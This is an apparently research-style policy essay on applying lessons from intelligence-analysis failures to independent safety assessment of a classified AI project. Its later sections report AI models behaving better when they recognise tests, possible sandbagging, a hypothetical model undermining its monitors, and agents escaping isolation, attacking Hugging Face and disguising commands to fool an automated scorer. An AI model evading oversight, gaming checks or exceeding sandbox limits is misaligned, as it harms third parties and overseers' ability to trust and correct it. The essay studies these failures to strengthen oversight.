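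It is also hard to check whether analysts follow the standards. In *Better Together* (2019), Alexandru Marcoci and colleagues asked 15 people to rate 64 reports on invented intelligence problems, using criteria from Directive 203. Raters agreed poorly with one another even after training, but averages across several raters were reliable. The study recommends at least three raters for each report. It did not test whether highly rated reports are more often right.

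Curlee points out that the directive binds analysts but not the leaders who suppress their work. A director can rewrite the directive or use it as a pretext, as she says the CIA did when it retracted 19 reports in February 2026. She wants Congress to put the standards into law and require that the intelligence committees receive a written reason for any recall, with the dissents preserved. Directors could still overrule their analysts, but the committees would know about it.

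### The ombudsman

The 2004 act also required the Director of National Intelligence to name an ombudsman to hear analysts' complaints about bias or political pressure. This lets analysts complain without going through their managers, who may be the source of the pressure.

Zulauf's inquiry into intelligence analysis about the 2020 election shows that the ombudsman's office can expose pressure, but his report reached the Senate two months after the vote. The report also depended on his willingness to risk his job.

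Curlee argues that the ombudsman is too weak because the position is under the Director of National Intelligence and reports up a chain of command that may be causing the problem. She proposes the legal protections of an inspector general, direct access to the congressional oversight committees, and written notice before any removal. These changes would make retaliation more visible and riskier for those responsible, though the president could presumably still remove the ombudsman after giving notice. Direct access to Congress could also let legislators use an unresolved complaint against their opponents, and managers might then cooperate less.

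### Experiments on structured techniques

Agencies also train analysts to follow set procedures, called structured analytic techniques. The best known is analysis of competing hypotheses, which Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, developed to stop analysts from collecting evidence only for their favorite explanation. An analyst draws a grid with the possible explanations across the top and the evidence down the side, and marks whether each item fits each explanation. Evidence that fits all of them, such as a tanker truck that would visit a depot whether or not chemical weapons were stored there, does not help the analyst choose between them. The analyst then favors the explanation with the least evidence against it.

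The Analysis of Competing Hypotheses technique has done poorly in tests. *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) compared analysts who had just learned it with analysts from the same cohort who had not. The trained group was better at judging which information was useful but gave slightly less accurate probabilities. *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) randomly assigned 50 analysts to use the technique or not. Those who used it skipped some steps. The evidence that it reduced bias was mixed, and it may have made their judgments less consistent and more prone to error.

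In an earlier experiment, reported in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Lehner, Adelman and colleagues, 2008), the technique reduced bias among people without professional experience in analysis but not among those with it.

The grid can mislead when reports share a source. An analyst could enter 20 of Curveball's reports in 20 rows and find 20 apparent pieces of evidence against the idea that Iraq had no mobile laboratories. The basic method doesn't require the analyst to check whether the rows are independent. The grid does leave a record that a reviewer can check, a benefit these experiments did not measure.

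Simple statistical methods worked better. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100 percent across the possible answers, then averaged them across analysts, which together cut the average error by 61 percent. Short training in probability also helps. In *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (2016), Welton Chang and colleagues found that forecasters with less than an hour of training were 6 to 11 percent more accurate than untrained forecasters in the tournaments that the Good Judgment Project won. These gains come from questions whose answers can be checked, and averaging would not have helped in 1973, when most analysts shared the same mistaken belief.

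### Evidence, incentives or another opinion

| Remedy | What it mainly changes | How it has performed |
|---|---|---|
| Rival agencies | Adds an opinion, and evidence if the rival has its own sources | Two agencies shared the same mistaken view of Hamas |
| Team B | Adds an opinion | Overstated several Soviet programs |
| Devil's advocate | Adds an opinion and protects one critic | Weaker than real dissent in experiments, and did not change policy in 2023 |
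| Discovery and sharing rules | Access to evidence | Analysts had the facts in 2009, but nobody followed them up |
| Source reviews and Directive 203 | Access to the weaknesses in the evidence | One encouraging estimate, and little proof of better accuracy |
| Ombudsman | Incentives | Exposed distortion in 2020, but after the election |
| Competing hypotheses | How an analyst arranges existing evidence | Mixed or negative results in experiments |

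The remedies that change access have the best case, because they directly address people's lack of facts in the earlier failures. A rival agency could not have told Elazar that the devices were off unless someone had told the agency. A devil's advocate who read only the Iraq estimate could not have known that the source for the mobile laboratories claim might be a fabricator.

But Israel already had the invasion plan in 2023, and more access would have helped only some of the people who misjudged it. V's superiors had the warning and could dismiss it without explaining what evidence would change their minds. Of the remedies here, only the ombudsman was designed mainly to change what happens to people who distort an assessment or refuse to. It also threatens senior officials the most, which may be why they have kept it weak. Adding a critic is much easier, since leaders can listen and still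 keep control of decisions, files and promotions.

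## What carries over to a classified AI project

As of early December 2026, the United States has no publicly known government project to build frontier AI. Private companies train the most capable models and decide when to use them. But during 2026 the government became more involved in testing those models and kept more of the results secret, so a few officials already have evidence about AI safety that outside scientists can't check.

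### What the government controls

The main civilian tester is a small Commerce Department unit, known for most of the year as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). On May 5, CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. It already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, and developers often gave it versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments.

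The page with the announcement was gone by May 11, according to a Reuters report carried in ARY News' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). White House officials had told CAISI to take it down, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. In June, officials also told the center to stop publishing its assessments of models while they carried out a new executive order, but it continued to test models internally.

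That White House order, signed on June 2, created a separate process centered on the NSA. After consulting other officials, the agency's director decides which models score high enough on the classified benchmark of hacking ability to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a covered model to selected partners. The order does not authorize a licensing requirement. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House had completed the framework by early August. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported later that month that the NSA's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part. In the autumn the administration declined to release key documents about the framework, despite an agreement it had reached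 with a nonprofit after a records lawsuit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

AI companies' cooperation with the government is not entirely voluntary. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. It also describes a June 5 presidential memorandum that tells the security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their own staff. The government is therefore becoming a major customer for the models it tests.

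On September 29 the heads of six technology companies signed an accord with President Trump. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called its principles "morally binding", but they are voluntary, as MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) notes.

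Five days later Trump created the "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" here means AI in general, not superhuman AI, because Trump had just ordered agencies to use the term in place of "Artificial Intelligence", as STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) explains. The force coordinates policy and does no research of its own. It has 120 days, until about February 1, 2027, to recommend what the government should do, and Clayton says it is considering mandatory reports of AI incidents. One of its stated aims is to keep America in the lead. Clayton also heads the intelligence community, which includes the NSA, so he both coordinates the effort to stay ahead and oversees part of the system for judging which models are dangerous.

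More direct government control is still only a proposal. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, wants the government to take over the companies. California has proposed emergency shutdown powers and independent monitors in AI laboratories, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *Policy can still work on short timelines*.

### The case for building it in secret

The best-known call for a government project came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a panel that advises Congress. Its 2024 annual report made a "Manhattan Project-like program" its leading recommendation. The program would race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. The panel wanted Congress to fund AI companies through long-term contracts and the defense secretary to give their suppliers priority for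 scarce goods. The recommendation focused on speed and included no method for deciding whether the result was safe. Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear comparisons like this one are misdirecting AI policy.

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner expects AI that can do AI research to squeeze years of progress into a year or less. A spy who stole a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or the ideas behind its training could hand that progress to China. He thinks private companies can't keep out a determined intelligence service, so he expects the work to end up in secure facilities under government direction.

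Aschenbrenner argues that secrecy also helps safety. A country with a comfortable lead can spend some months on alignment, the problem of making AI reliably do what its developers intend, while a country in a close race can't. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), a paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, gives this some support with a mathematical model in which each team can move faster by skimping on safety. The danger rises with the number of teams and with how much they know about one another's progress, because a team that can see a close rival has more reason to cut corners. But the model treats safety as a choice, so it leaves out teams that want to be safe and make a mistake they can't see.

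Secrecy can also prevent misuse. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) criticizes the June order but accepts that a classified benchmark keeps adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. She worries, however, that developers without clearances might not learn how their own model scored, and that many of the people who defend power grids and banks might not learn this either.

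### The case against

Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, argues in *Training AGI in Secret Would Be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025) that a secret project would leave alignment to the few people allowed to study the newest model. Most of the world's experts would be working on older, weaker systems without knowing it. The insiders would be rushed and share many of the same assumptions, and the public would have no say in a decision that affected everyone.

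A subtle flaw in a safety argument is more likely to be caught when more experts review the argument. Suppose, for illustration, that each expert has a 2 percent chance of noticing the flaw. Twenty insiders would have a 33 percent chance of catching it between them, and 200 experts would have a 98 percent chance. The real gain would be smaller, because experts who trained together tend to miss the same things, and many flaws can be found only by someone who can run the model.

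Openness would help competitors too. Bostrom concluded in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that sharing code and methods could tighten a race and leave less time for safety, but that letting outsiders contribute to a project's safety work and supervise its plans looked desirable. That seems about right, because critics mostly want to know which tests the developers ran and what happened, rather than the weights and training methods a rival wants. Some information is useful to both. A report on how a model broke into a network may describe the method it used, and a technique that gets a model to reveal its full abilities is useful to anyone building one. Still, hiding the weights is much easier to justify than hiding that a model failed a test.

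It also matters whether rivals already have the secrets. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin says it is entirely possible that the Chinese government is stealing weights from American companies, which would give it fuller access to frontier models than the US government has. He wants Congress to make the companies fix this before they train more powerful models. If the weights are being stolen, classifying test results before securing them would keep American scientists from learning about models that the Chinese government could already examine.

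Secrecy and centralization are separate choices, since a government could classify several competing projects or run a single open one. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examined centralization in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). Merging the Western projects would end the race among them, but it might spur China to race harder. It could simplify security, but it would also create one very attractive target, and governments could help several projects protect themselves without merging them. The clearest effect they found was that a single project would concentrate power and remove the checks that rivals place on one another. They leaned against merging, but thought it more useful to improve whichever arrangement comes about.

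Having several projects also makes it easier to catch mistakes. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's publicly released models and published the results. A single project would have no peer to swap models with, and a government running several classified projects would get the same benefit only if it let their testers talk to each other.

### One decision inside a secret project

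Suppose a classified project has trained a new model, and its director must decide whether to let the model write the software that trains and monitors the next one. The model won't be released to customers, but it could still do harm because it would be working on the project's most sensitive code, perhaps including its own safeguards. The current American framework counts its 30 days back from a release, so a model kept for internal use need never enter the framework.

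Suppose three teams test the model, each in its own compartment. The security team sees it try to reach a server that had nothing to do with its task. The behavior team finds that it follows rules more carefully when a task looks like a test. The team that runs the computers discovers a gap in the activity logs. Before these findings, the chance that the model would undermine its monitors was 2 percent, and each finding is five times as likely if the model would do so than if it would not. Each team knows only its own finding, so it should put the chance at about 9 percent. The director has told the teams to raise the alarm at 20 percent, so nobody does. Someone who knew all three findings should put the chance at about 72 percent.

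The figure would be lower if a single software fault explained both the server and the missing logs, and only someone with both teams' records could find out. CAISI already convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from across the government who could combine findings like these. This would work only if the members were allowed to share what they knew with each other and one of them was responsible for following up.

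The project has one test that could settle the matter. For two weeks, the model does what appears to be real work and gets an opportunity to tamper with its monitoring. The test ties up computers needed for training, and it may stop working once later models learn about it. The head of evaluations therefore has good reasons to use it sparingly, much as Zeira did with his listening devices.

Suppose the test catches 80 percent of dangerous models, and using a dangerous model would be as bad as losing 100 weeks. If we ignore false alarms, the test is worth a two-week delay when the chance of danger is above 2.5 percent. A head of evaluations who puts the chance at 1 percent would reasonably skip it, while a director who puts it at 10 percent would run it. If the harm were a catastrophe, the threshold would be far lower, but an official who was confident enough that the model was safe could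 still refuse. The director would then be relying on the judgment of the person with the least doubt and might not know it, as Elazar did not in 1973.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) raises a related objection to the June order. The NSA's director helps set the standard for covered models and also decides which models meet it, with no outside body to catch errors. The arrangement is less closed than Zeira's because the director must consult other officials, but they all work for the same administration.

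Suppose the project's director receives reassuring reports from the behavior team, the security office and a contractor, along with a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. If all four documents rest on the same test, they provide little more evidence than one, like the reports that came from Curveball. AI projects are especially prone to this shared-source error because teams reuse the same testing software, and often the same AI model to grade the answers, so a fault in either affects every report. The director would learn more from a list of the separate tests than from more reports based on the same one.

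Finally, suppose the president has promised on television that the new system will be in use by July 4. When the model fails a test, people look for a flaw in the test, change it and try again until the model passes. A dangerous model that fails each version 80 percent of the time has a 49 percent chance of passing at least one of three, if the results are independent. It can pass this way even if every change to the test is sensible and nobody lies. Engineers might also train the model on the examples it failed, which could teach it to pass without making it safer elsewhere.

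American leaders have committed themselves to staying ahead in AI, though they have not promised a date for AGI. Trump put off signing the June order because he did not want to impede the country's lead over China, according to Biometric Update's *Trump's frontier AI plan leaves public safeguards unanswered*. "The risk of not being first is high," Clayton told The Wall Street Journal, as quoted in Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* (2026). Opposition is also strong. By Wiblin's account, four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. Rovner's model predicts pressure on assessments when a leader has made a commitment and faces strong opposition. A leader would be tempted to bend a classified test, because they could announce that a model had passed without showing anyone the test.

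So far there is more evidence that the White House could apply such pressure than that it has. In April it asked a former Anthropic researcher to resign days after he had begun to lead CAISI, which some officials attributed to the administration's feud with the company. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the center, by then renamed, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Neither event shows that anyone altered an assessment, but testers who remember the request to resign may be careful about what they put in the informal reports.

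### What testers can do that spies can't

Testers can copy an AI model, give it the same task thousands of times and change one word to see what happens, whereas nobody could rerun October 1973 to see how Sadat would have acted in a slightly different mood. Testers can also examine the model's internal workings, though they understand these only partly. If a model misbehaves in one task out of 1,000, testers who run 3,000 independent trials have a 95 percent chance of catching it at least once.

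This advantage shrinks if the model can tell when someone is testing it. If it recognizes 90 percent of the trials and behaves well in those, only 300 of the 3,000 can reveal bad behavior, and the chance of catching it falls to 26 percent. If it recognizes all of them, more trials don't help.

In 2025, models could already partly tell tests from real use, and today's models are much more capable. Joe Needham and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), gave models transcripts from both tests and real use. Shown one of each, the best model would have rated the test as more test-like about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for a simple human baseline.

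Models also behave differently when they recognize a test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Bronson Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as hiding what it had done. The rate of these actions in their tests fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the model often reasoned that it was probably being tested, and the experiments showed that this belief made it behave better, so the researchers couldn't rule out that it caused part of the improvement.

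A model may have learned to distinguish tests from real work simply because tests look artificial, so it need not be an enemy like Sadat, who deliberately disguised his attack as an exercise. The result for testers is similar, since good behavior during a test is weaker evidence than they think of how the model will behave afterward.

The Los Alamos physicists could calculate a limit for burning air, but AI testers have no settled theory for calculating how far a model's behavior in use can depart from its behavior in tests. Nobody therefore knows how to calculate a safety factor, even if a project director asks for one. Under the formula from Ord and colleagues, most of the remaining risk is then that the argument for safety is wrong, and repeating the same test will not reduce that risk.

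Testers have a partial substitute for the physicists' pessimistic assumptions. They can assume that a model would try to do harm and test whether it could. Removing the model's safeguards before testing, as CAISI's partners often do, serves this purpose. If a model can't break into a network even with the testers' help, it is safe in that respect regardless of its inclinations. This argument fails if the model deliberately underperforms during the test, and it stops applying as models improve. It may already no longer apply to hacking, since Stanciuc notes that AI agents had breached companies weeks before the White House completed its testing framework.

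AI projects can also check predictions sooner than intelligence agencies can. A project that puts a model to work will learn within weeks whether many of its testers' predictions were right. Scoring those predictions would weaken the testers' incentive to agree with the boss. Scoring would work less well for a model that behaved until it had a chance to do serious damage. Testers who had called such a model safe every month would have an excellent record until then, as Zeira did in the summer of 1973.

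### The tests that were set up wrong

Even a project that removed every pressure on its testers could misread its own tests. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models, including Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, had broken into the systems of three real organizations during cybersecurity evaluations. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the company had misconfigured the evaluations and that the problem dated back to April. Mythos 5 had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

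Another case became public in October. Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing between May and August, according to a New York Times report cited by MeriTalk.

Anthropic had advantages that no intelligence service has over its target. It built the models, designed the tests and could read the records. It also had strong commercial reasons to avoid attacking strangers. Even so, at least three months passed between the first affected evaluations and the disclosure. The reported cause of the break-ins was a faulty setup rather than a leader's demand for a particular result. Competition may have hurried the testers, but hurry and fear need different remedies, and protecting people who dissent does not fix a fault that nobody has noticed.

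The break-ins also show how a wrong belief about a test can lead people to misread its results. A tester who thinks the target is artificial will record a successful attack as a high score for hacking ability, even when the target is a real company and the attack is a crime in progress. Dayan made a similar mistake about the listening devices.

Classification would help contain a faulty test but could make it harder to detect. If the project had kept its computers physically disconnected from the internet, the models could not have reached those three organizations. But when a real company is broken into, its staff may find traces and complain. A faulty test inside a sealed laboratory leaves traces only in records that the people who set up the test already believe they understand.

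## How independent safety assessment could work inside a classified AI project

Someone who did not set up the tests therefore has to read those records. Anthropic accepts this for its own models. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that outside evaluators should know how a test can go wrong, hold no shares in the company and not depend on it for money. A retired professor could meet all of these conditions and still learn little if the project showed her only a summary.

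### Six parts of independence

An assessor needs at least six things, and each of them would have helped in an earlier failure.

| What the assessor needs | What it means in a classified AI project | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Use of the model itself and the raw test results | Elazar did not know that the listening devices were off |
| Choice of tests | Authority to run a test the project would rather skip | Zeira alone decided when to use the devices |
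| Technical skill | Ability to redo the analysis and spot a faulty setup | Agencies with less nuclear expertise outvoted the Energy Department on the aluminum tubes |
| Secure tenure | Pay and a career that survive an unwelcome finding | WINPAC managers forced out analysts who pressed for a reassessment |
| A route outside | A reader whom the project's director does not control | A warning of war took almost 14 hours to get past Zeira's office |
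| Power to stop work | A decision the director has to obey | V's superiors could dismiss a correct warning in 2023 without answering it |

An assessor who has only some of these can still fail. V had access and skill but could not make anyone act. Zulauf had to risk his job to use his legal route to the Senate.

Some parts of independent assessment are also much harder for a project's director to accept than others. Hiring skilled reviewers and showing them results is fairly easy. Letting them choose a test may use up weeks of computing time, and letting them stop work means giving up control. A director who mainly wants the project to look well supervised would probably hire skilled reviewers and give them access, but not let them choose tests or stop work.

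### Hastings-Woodhouse's design

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) tries to supply nearly all six. She interviewed experts in AI safety and governance. The paper considers how to make such a project less dangerous if it happens, and takes no position on whether the government should centralize AI development.

Hastings-Woodhouse's design starts with reports from the technical teams. A team would have to report at regular intervals, such as every quarter, whenever a model showed one of a listed set of dangerous abilities, and each time the project's effective compute (computing power, adjusted for better algorithms) grew by a set factor. Companies have used different factors for their own tests, which she gives as 2 for OpenAI, 4 for Anthropic and 6 for Google DeepMind. If effective compute grew 64-fold, a team would file six reports under OpenAI's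 factor, three under Anthropic's and two under Google DeepMind's. She wants the level that triggers a report to be well below the level that triggers a pause, so that leaders have time to react.

Each report would go to the project's leaders, an audit team and a risk team. For emergencies, she suggests copying CRITIC, the system the US government set up in 1959 to send urgent warnings to the president and other top officials. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than an hour. Sending warnings to several readers at once would have made it much harder for Zeira's office to withhold one. But in CRITIC as she describes it, only the NSA could transmit a message, and she suggests that the NSA run the new system too. The FBI agent who tried to report Mihdhar's visa in January 2000 also needed someone else to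 release his message, so automatic sending matters more than speed.

The list of dangerous abilities has a weakness that no reporting rule can fix. A team can report an ability only if its tests reveal it. If someone sets up the test wrongly, or the model underperforms on purpose, the ability won't trigger a report.

Under the design, even a junior technical employee could halt a training run by contacting one designated person. That person would have no dealings with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The employee might then have an hour to justify the halt in writing, and a longer pause would need approval from more senior people, and eventually from a board. Hastings-Woodhouse compares this to Toyota's factories, where any worker can stop the production line. She admits that a saboteur could abuse this power, and offers a weaker version in which staff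 request a pause and the audit or risk team quickly decides.

Models would also stop at four kinds of checkpoint:

- before pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data;
- after pre-training;
- before the project uses the model internally;
- before the model gets access to any further systems, data or computing power.

At each checkpoint, the technical team would present a safety case to the board, and the model could proceed only if a supermajority voted yes. The last two checkpoints would cover the director's decision, described in the previous section, about whether to let a model write the software that trains and monitors its successor.

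Requiring a supermajority makes a board much more likely to block a flawed model when only some members notice the flaw. Suppose a board has five members, and each independently has a 30 percent chance of noticing a serious flaw and voting no. If three votes are enough to proceed, three members have to notice the flaw to block the model, which has a 16 percent chance of happening. If the model needs four votes, two objectors can block it, and the chance rises to 47 percent. If a single member who noticed the flaw could convince the others, the chance would be 83 percent, so the board should debate before it votes.

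The board would consist of civilian technical experts with the same access to data centers, information and staff as on-site contractors. In 1945 the Manhattan Project's Interim Committee, which advised the president on atomic energy, took advice from four physicists who were not full members and whose recommendations were not binding. By contrast, Hastings-Woodhouse wants the experts to have the votes. They would decide whether a model is safe to train or use, while elected leaders and their advisers would decide what to use it for and how to deal with rival countries. She concedes that these decisions are hard to separate, since fear of falling behind can change how much risk a board member will accept.

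The audit team would check whether people followed the safety rules and try to show how the safety methods could fail. The risk team would estimate the chance of each kind of catastrophe at every checkpoint and several steps ahead, but would have no say over whether to proceed. This separation follows a 1983 National Research Council report, which warned that people distort their picture of a risk when they are also deciding what to do about it. The report did not recommend separate staffs, because the two groups might stop talking. Hastings-Woodhouse does separate them, and relies on frequent meetings to keep them in touch.

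She is probably right to separate them. An estimator who must also defend the schedule has the same problem as the analyst in Prendergast's model, who knows what answer the boss hopes for. But meetings between the separate teams may not be enough. At the June 2001 meeting in New York, Dave and Jane withheld what they knew from the *Cole* agents, so the audit, risk and safety teams would need the right to open each other's files.

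### Where the design needs help from outside

The board's binding power would come from an act of Congress. A president could set up the audit team, the risk team and the checkpoints without Congress, but could also abolish them. Congress would also have to change whistleblower law, because it is unclear whether existing protections cover people who use an agency's internal dissent channel. Contractors are protected if they report "a substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, which is hard to prove about an AI system that hasn't yet caused harm. Hastings-Woodhouse prefers a rule that covers anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

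If Congress followed her models, the president would nominate the board's members and the Senate would confirm them. The president could also order training to stop, and officials named by the White House would be among the first to read the emergency reports. The design therefore protects a worried president from a reckless project director, but it offers much less protection if the president is reckless.

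The shortage of experts may be the hardest problem to fix. Hastings-Woodhouse writes that few people know both AI and auditing, and a survey of 111 AI experts found that most had not heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk. A centralized project might also have already hired most of the experts who knew these ideas. She suggests drawing on CAISI and a few independent organizations, but the board, the audit team and the risk team would all recruit from the same small group.

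She also thinks nobody can yet write a complete safety case for a model much more advanced than today's, and that the project would therefore probably have to pause. If leaders aren't willing to wait, they will be tempted to lower the standard until the technical teams can meet it.

### What existing review bodies can do

Hastings-Woodhouse's favorite model for the board is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees safety at the Energy Department's nuclear weapons sites. It has up to five members, no more than three from one party, and the law requires them to be respected experts in nuclear safety. The department must let the board into its facilities and respond to the board's recommendations, but may reject them.

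Even the board's access depended on the department. In May 2018 the Energy Department issued an order that narrowed the board's oversight. The order excluded many lower-hazard buildings and the safety of workers on the sites, and it let officials withhold documents about pending decisions. The board objected that the order conflicted with its statute. Congress strengthened the board's right of access in December 2019, and the department revised its order the following year. A dispute of that length may do limited damage at nuclear weapons sites, which change slowly, but an AI project could train several generations of models in the same time.

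Unlike the weapons board, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, has binding power. It can refuse a license or shut down a plant. But that power also gives others a reason to try to control the commission. In June 2025 President Trump fired Christopher Hanson, one of its commissioners, who said he was given no cause.

Employees of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can challenge its decisions through a procedure for differing professional opinions. The complaint goes to a panel of three, who ideally have relevant expertise and come from outside the employee's chain of command, and the employee can appeal the outcome. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a similar procedure in which members of the audit team form the panel and a stand-in argues the case so that the dissenter stays anonymous. In a small compartment, colleagues could probably still guess who the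 dissenter was.

Michael Peck, a former senior NRC inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, used the procedure in 2013 to argue that the plant should shut down until its operator had proved that the equipment could withstand earthquakes on nearby faults. The panel disagreed with him, and a senior agency official rejected his appeal in 2014. Peck may have been wrong. The procedure gave him a reasoned answer, which V never got from the lieutenant colonel in 2023, but the agency he was criticizing chose the people who judged his case.

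Inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal agencies, have broad rights to records and can subpoena documents. They are good at reconstructing what went wrong. The CIA's inspector general found that 50 to 60 people had read the cables about Mihdhar and Hazmi, though only years after the attacks. But inspectors general can't order anyone to stop work, and the defense secretary can block an inquiry by the Pentagon's inspector general to protect national security, as long as Congress is told why. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a special inspector general with technical staff for the AI project. Job security is the weak point here too. In January 2025 Trump fired about 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires. A judge ruled that September that he had broken the law, but did not reinstate the eight who had sued.

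Scientists with clearances and jobs elsewhere are better protected, because their salaries don't depend on the project they assess. JASON, a group made up mostly of university professors, has advised the US government on secret technical questions since 1960. In 1995 it concluded that the country could keep its nuclear weapons reliable without test explosions, which helped President Clinton decide to seek a complete ban on testing. In 2006 it reviewed research by the weapons laboratories and found that the plutonium cores of most American weapons would last at least 100 years, much longer than earlier estimates. That finding weakened the case for making new cores quickly.

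But JASON answers the questions its sponsors ask, using the data they provide, and has no power to halt a project. Sponsors can also withdraw their funding. In 2002 a Pentagon research agency did so after JASON refused new members the agency had proposed, and in 2019 the Pentagon ended the group's main contract. Each time, another government office took over the funding. JASON survived because it had several possible sponsors, but a reviewer of a single secret AI project would have only one.

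### When two reviewers count as little more than one

A project could combine several of these bodies so that one would catch a fault another missed. How much this helps depends on why they miss faults.

Suppose two reviewers each miss 20 percent of the faults in safety tests. If their misses are independent, both miss 20 percent of 20 percent, or 4 percent. Now suppose that half of each reviewer's misses have a shared cause, such as a gap in the activity logs that both rely on, so both miss the same 10 percent of faults. Among the other 90 percent, each misses one fault in nine by chance, so both miss about 1.1 percent of the total. Together they miss about 11 percent, nearly three times as many as independent reviewers would.

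Adding more reviewers doesn't solve this. If they all share the same cause of error, a third reviewer reduces the share of faults missed only from 11 percent to about 10, and even a hundredth can't get it below 10. A weaker reviewer who works in a different way is more useful. If the second reviewer misses 40 percent of faults but for unrelated reasons, the pair miss only 8 percent.

So the audit team should avoid the project's testing software where it can, and at least one reviewer should work from the original logs. Board members should also have different professional backgrounds. One of Hastings-Woodhouse's own suggestions conflicts with this independence. She would let the risk team use the project's AI models to help forecast danger, with the board's approval. If those models shared a flaw with the one under review, the forecast and the model's apparent good behavior could both be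 misleading for the same reason.

### What outsiders found at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI gave hacking tasks to tens of thousands of AI agents, models that work through long tasks on their own. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. Roughly 700 of those took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

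OpenAI invited two people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, to study what the agents had done. The investigators spent six days at the company over three visits and produced a joint report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI did not pay them, but it gave them about $400,000 of free access to its models.

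The investigators could read the agents' recorded reasoning, which surprisingly suggested that the attack was aimed mainly at learning how the automated scorer worked, rather than at stealing the answers. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed, which the test's designers estimate is true of 30 to 40 percent of its target programs. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating, so they looked for ways to fool it. Some learned to disguise the commands they had run. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained such fakes, all of them small experiments as far as the investigators could tell.

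Much of the value of the visit came from the investigators challenging the data. OpenAI first provided about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of the break-in. Such a set can show how agents attacked, but not reliably how many joined in or what the rest were doing. The investigators asked how OpenAI had selected the transcripts and noted the set's limits in their drafts. OpenAI invited them back and provided a broader set, which brought the total to about 1,300. They then picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. From this they judged that their transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95 percent of the relevant messages. The new data led them to revise the report substantially. If OpenAI had kept to the original plan of a two-day visit, its first selection of transcripts would have shaped their conclusions.

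The investigators could not run the unreleased model that accounted for about 95 percent of the agents in the attack, because OpenAI had cut off access to it, even for its own researchers. The terms of the visit excluded how training had produced the behavior, whether the safeguards worked, and whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. The terms also excluded OpenAI's own investigation and its plans for repairs. OpenAI had copied the message records on July 20, after agents had gained administrator rights over the system that stored them, so the investigators couldn't rule out tampering, though they thought it was unlikely.

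According to The Decoder, a technology news site, METR thinks a thorough investigation needs broad access, including the ability to run every model involved, complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and searches of the training data for similar behavior. At OpenAI the investigators had the transcripts and the interviews.

The investigators also had a shared-cause problem of their own. Many transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments, too much for three people to read in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that ran about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. METR reports that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive.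 A second analysis agent, asked to check, suggested that the first had overstated the problem, since other agents had approved the act. The investigators saw no proof that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them, but they were not confident that they would have noticed.

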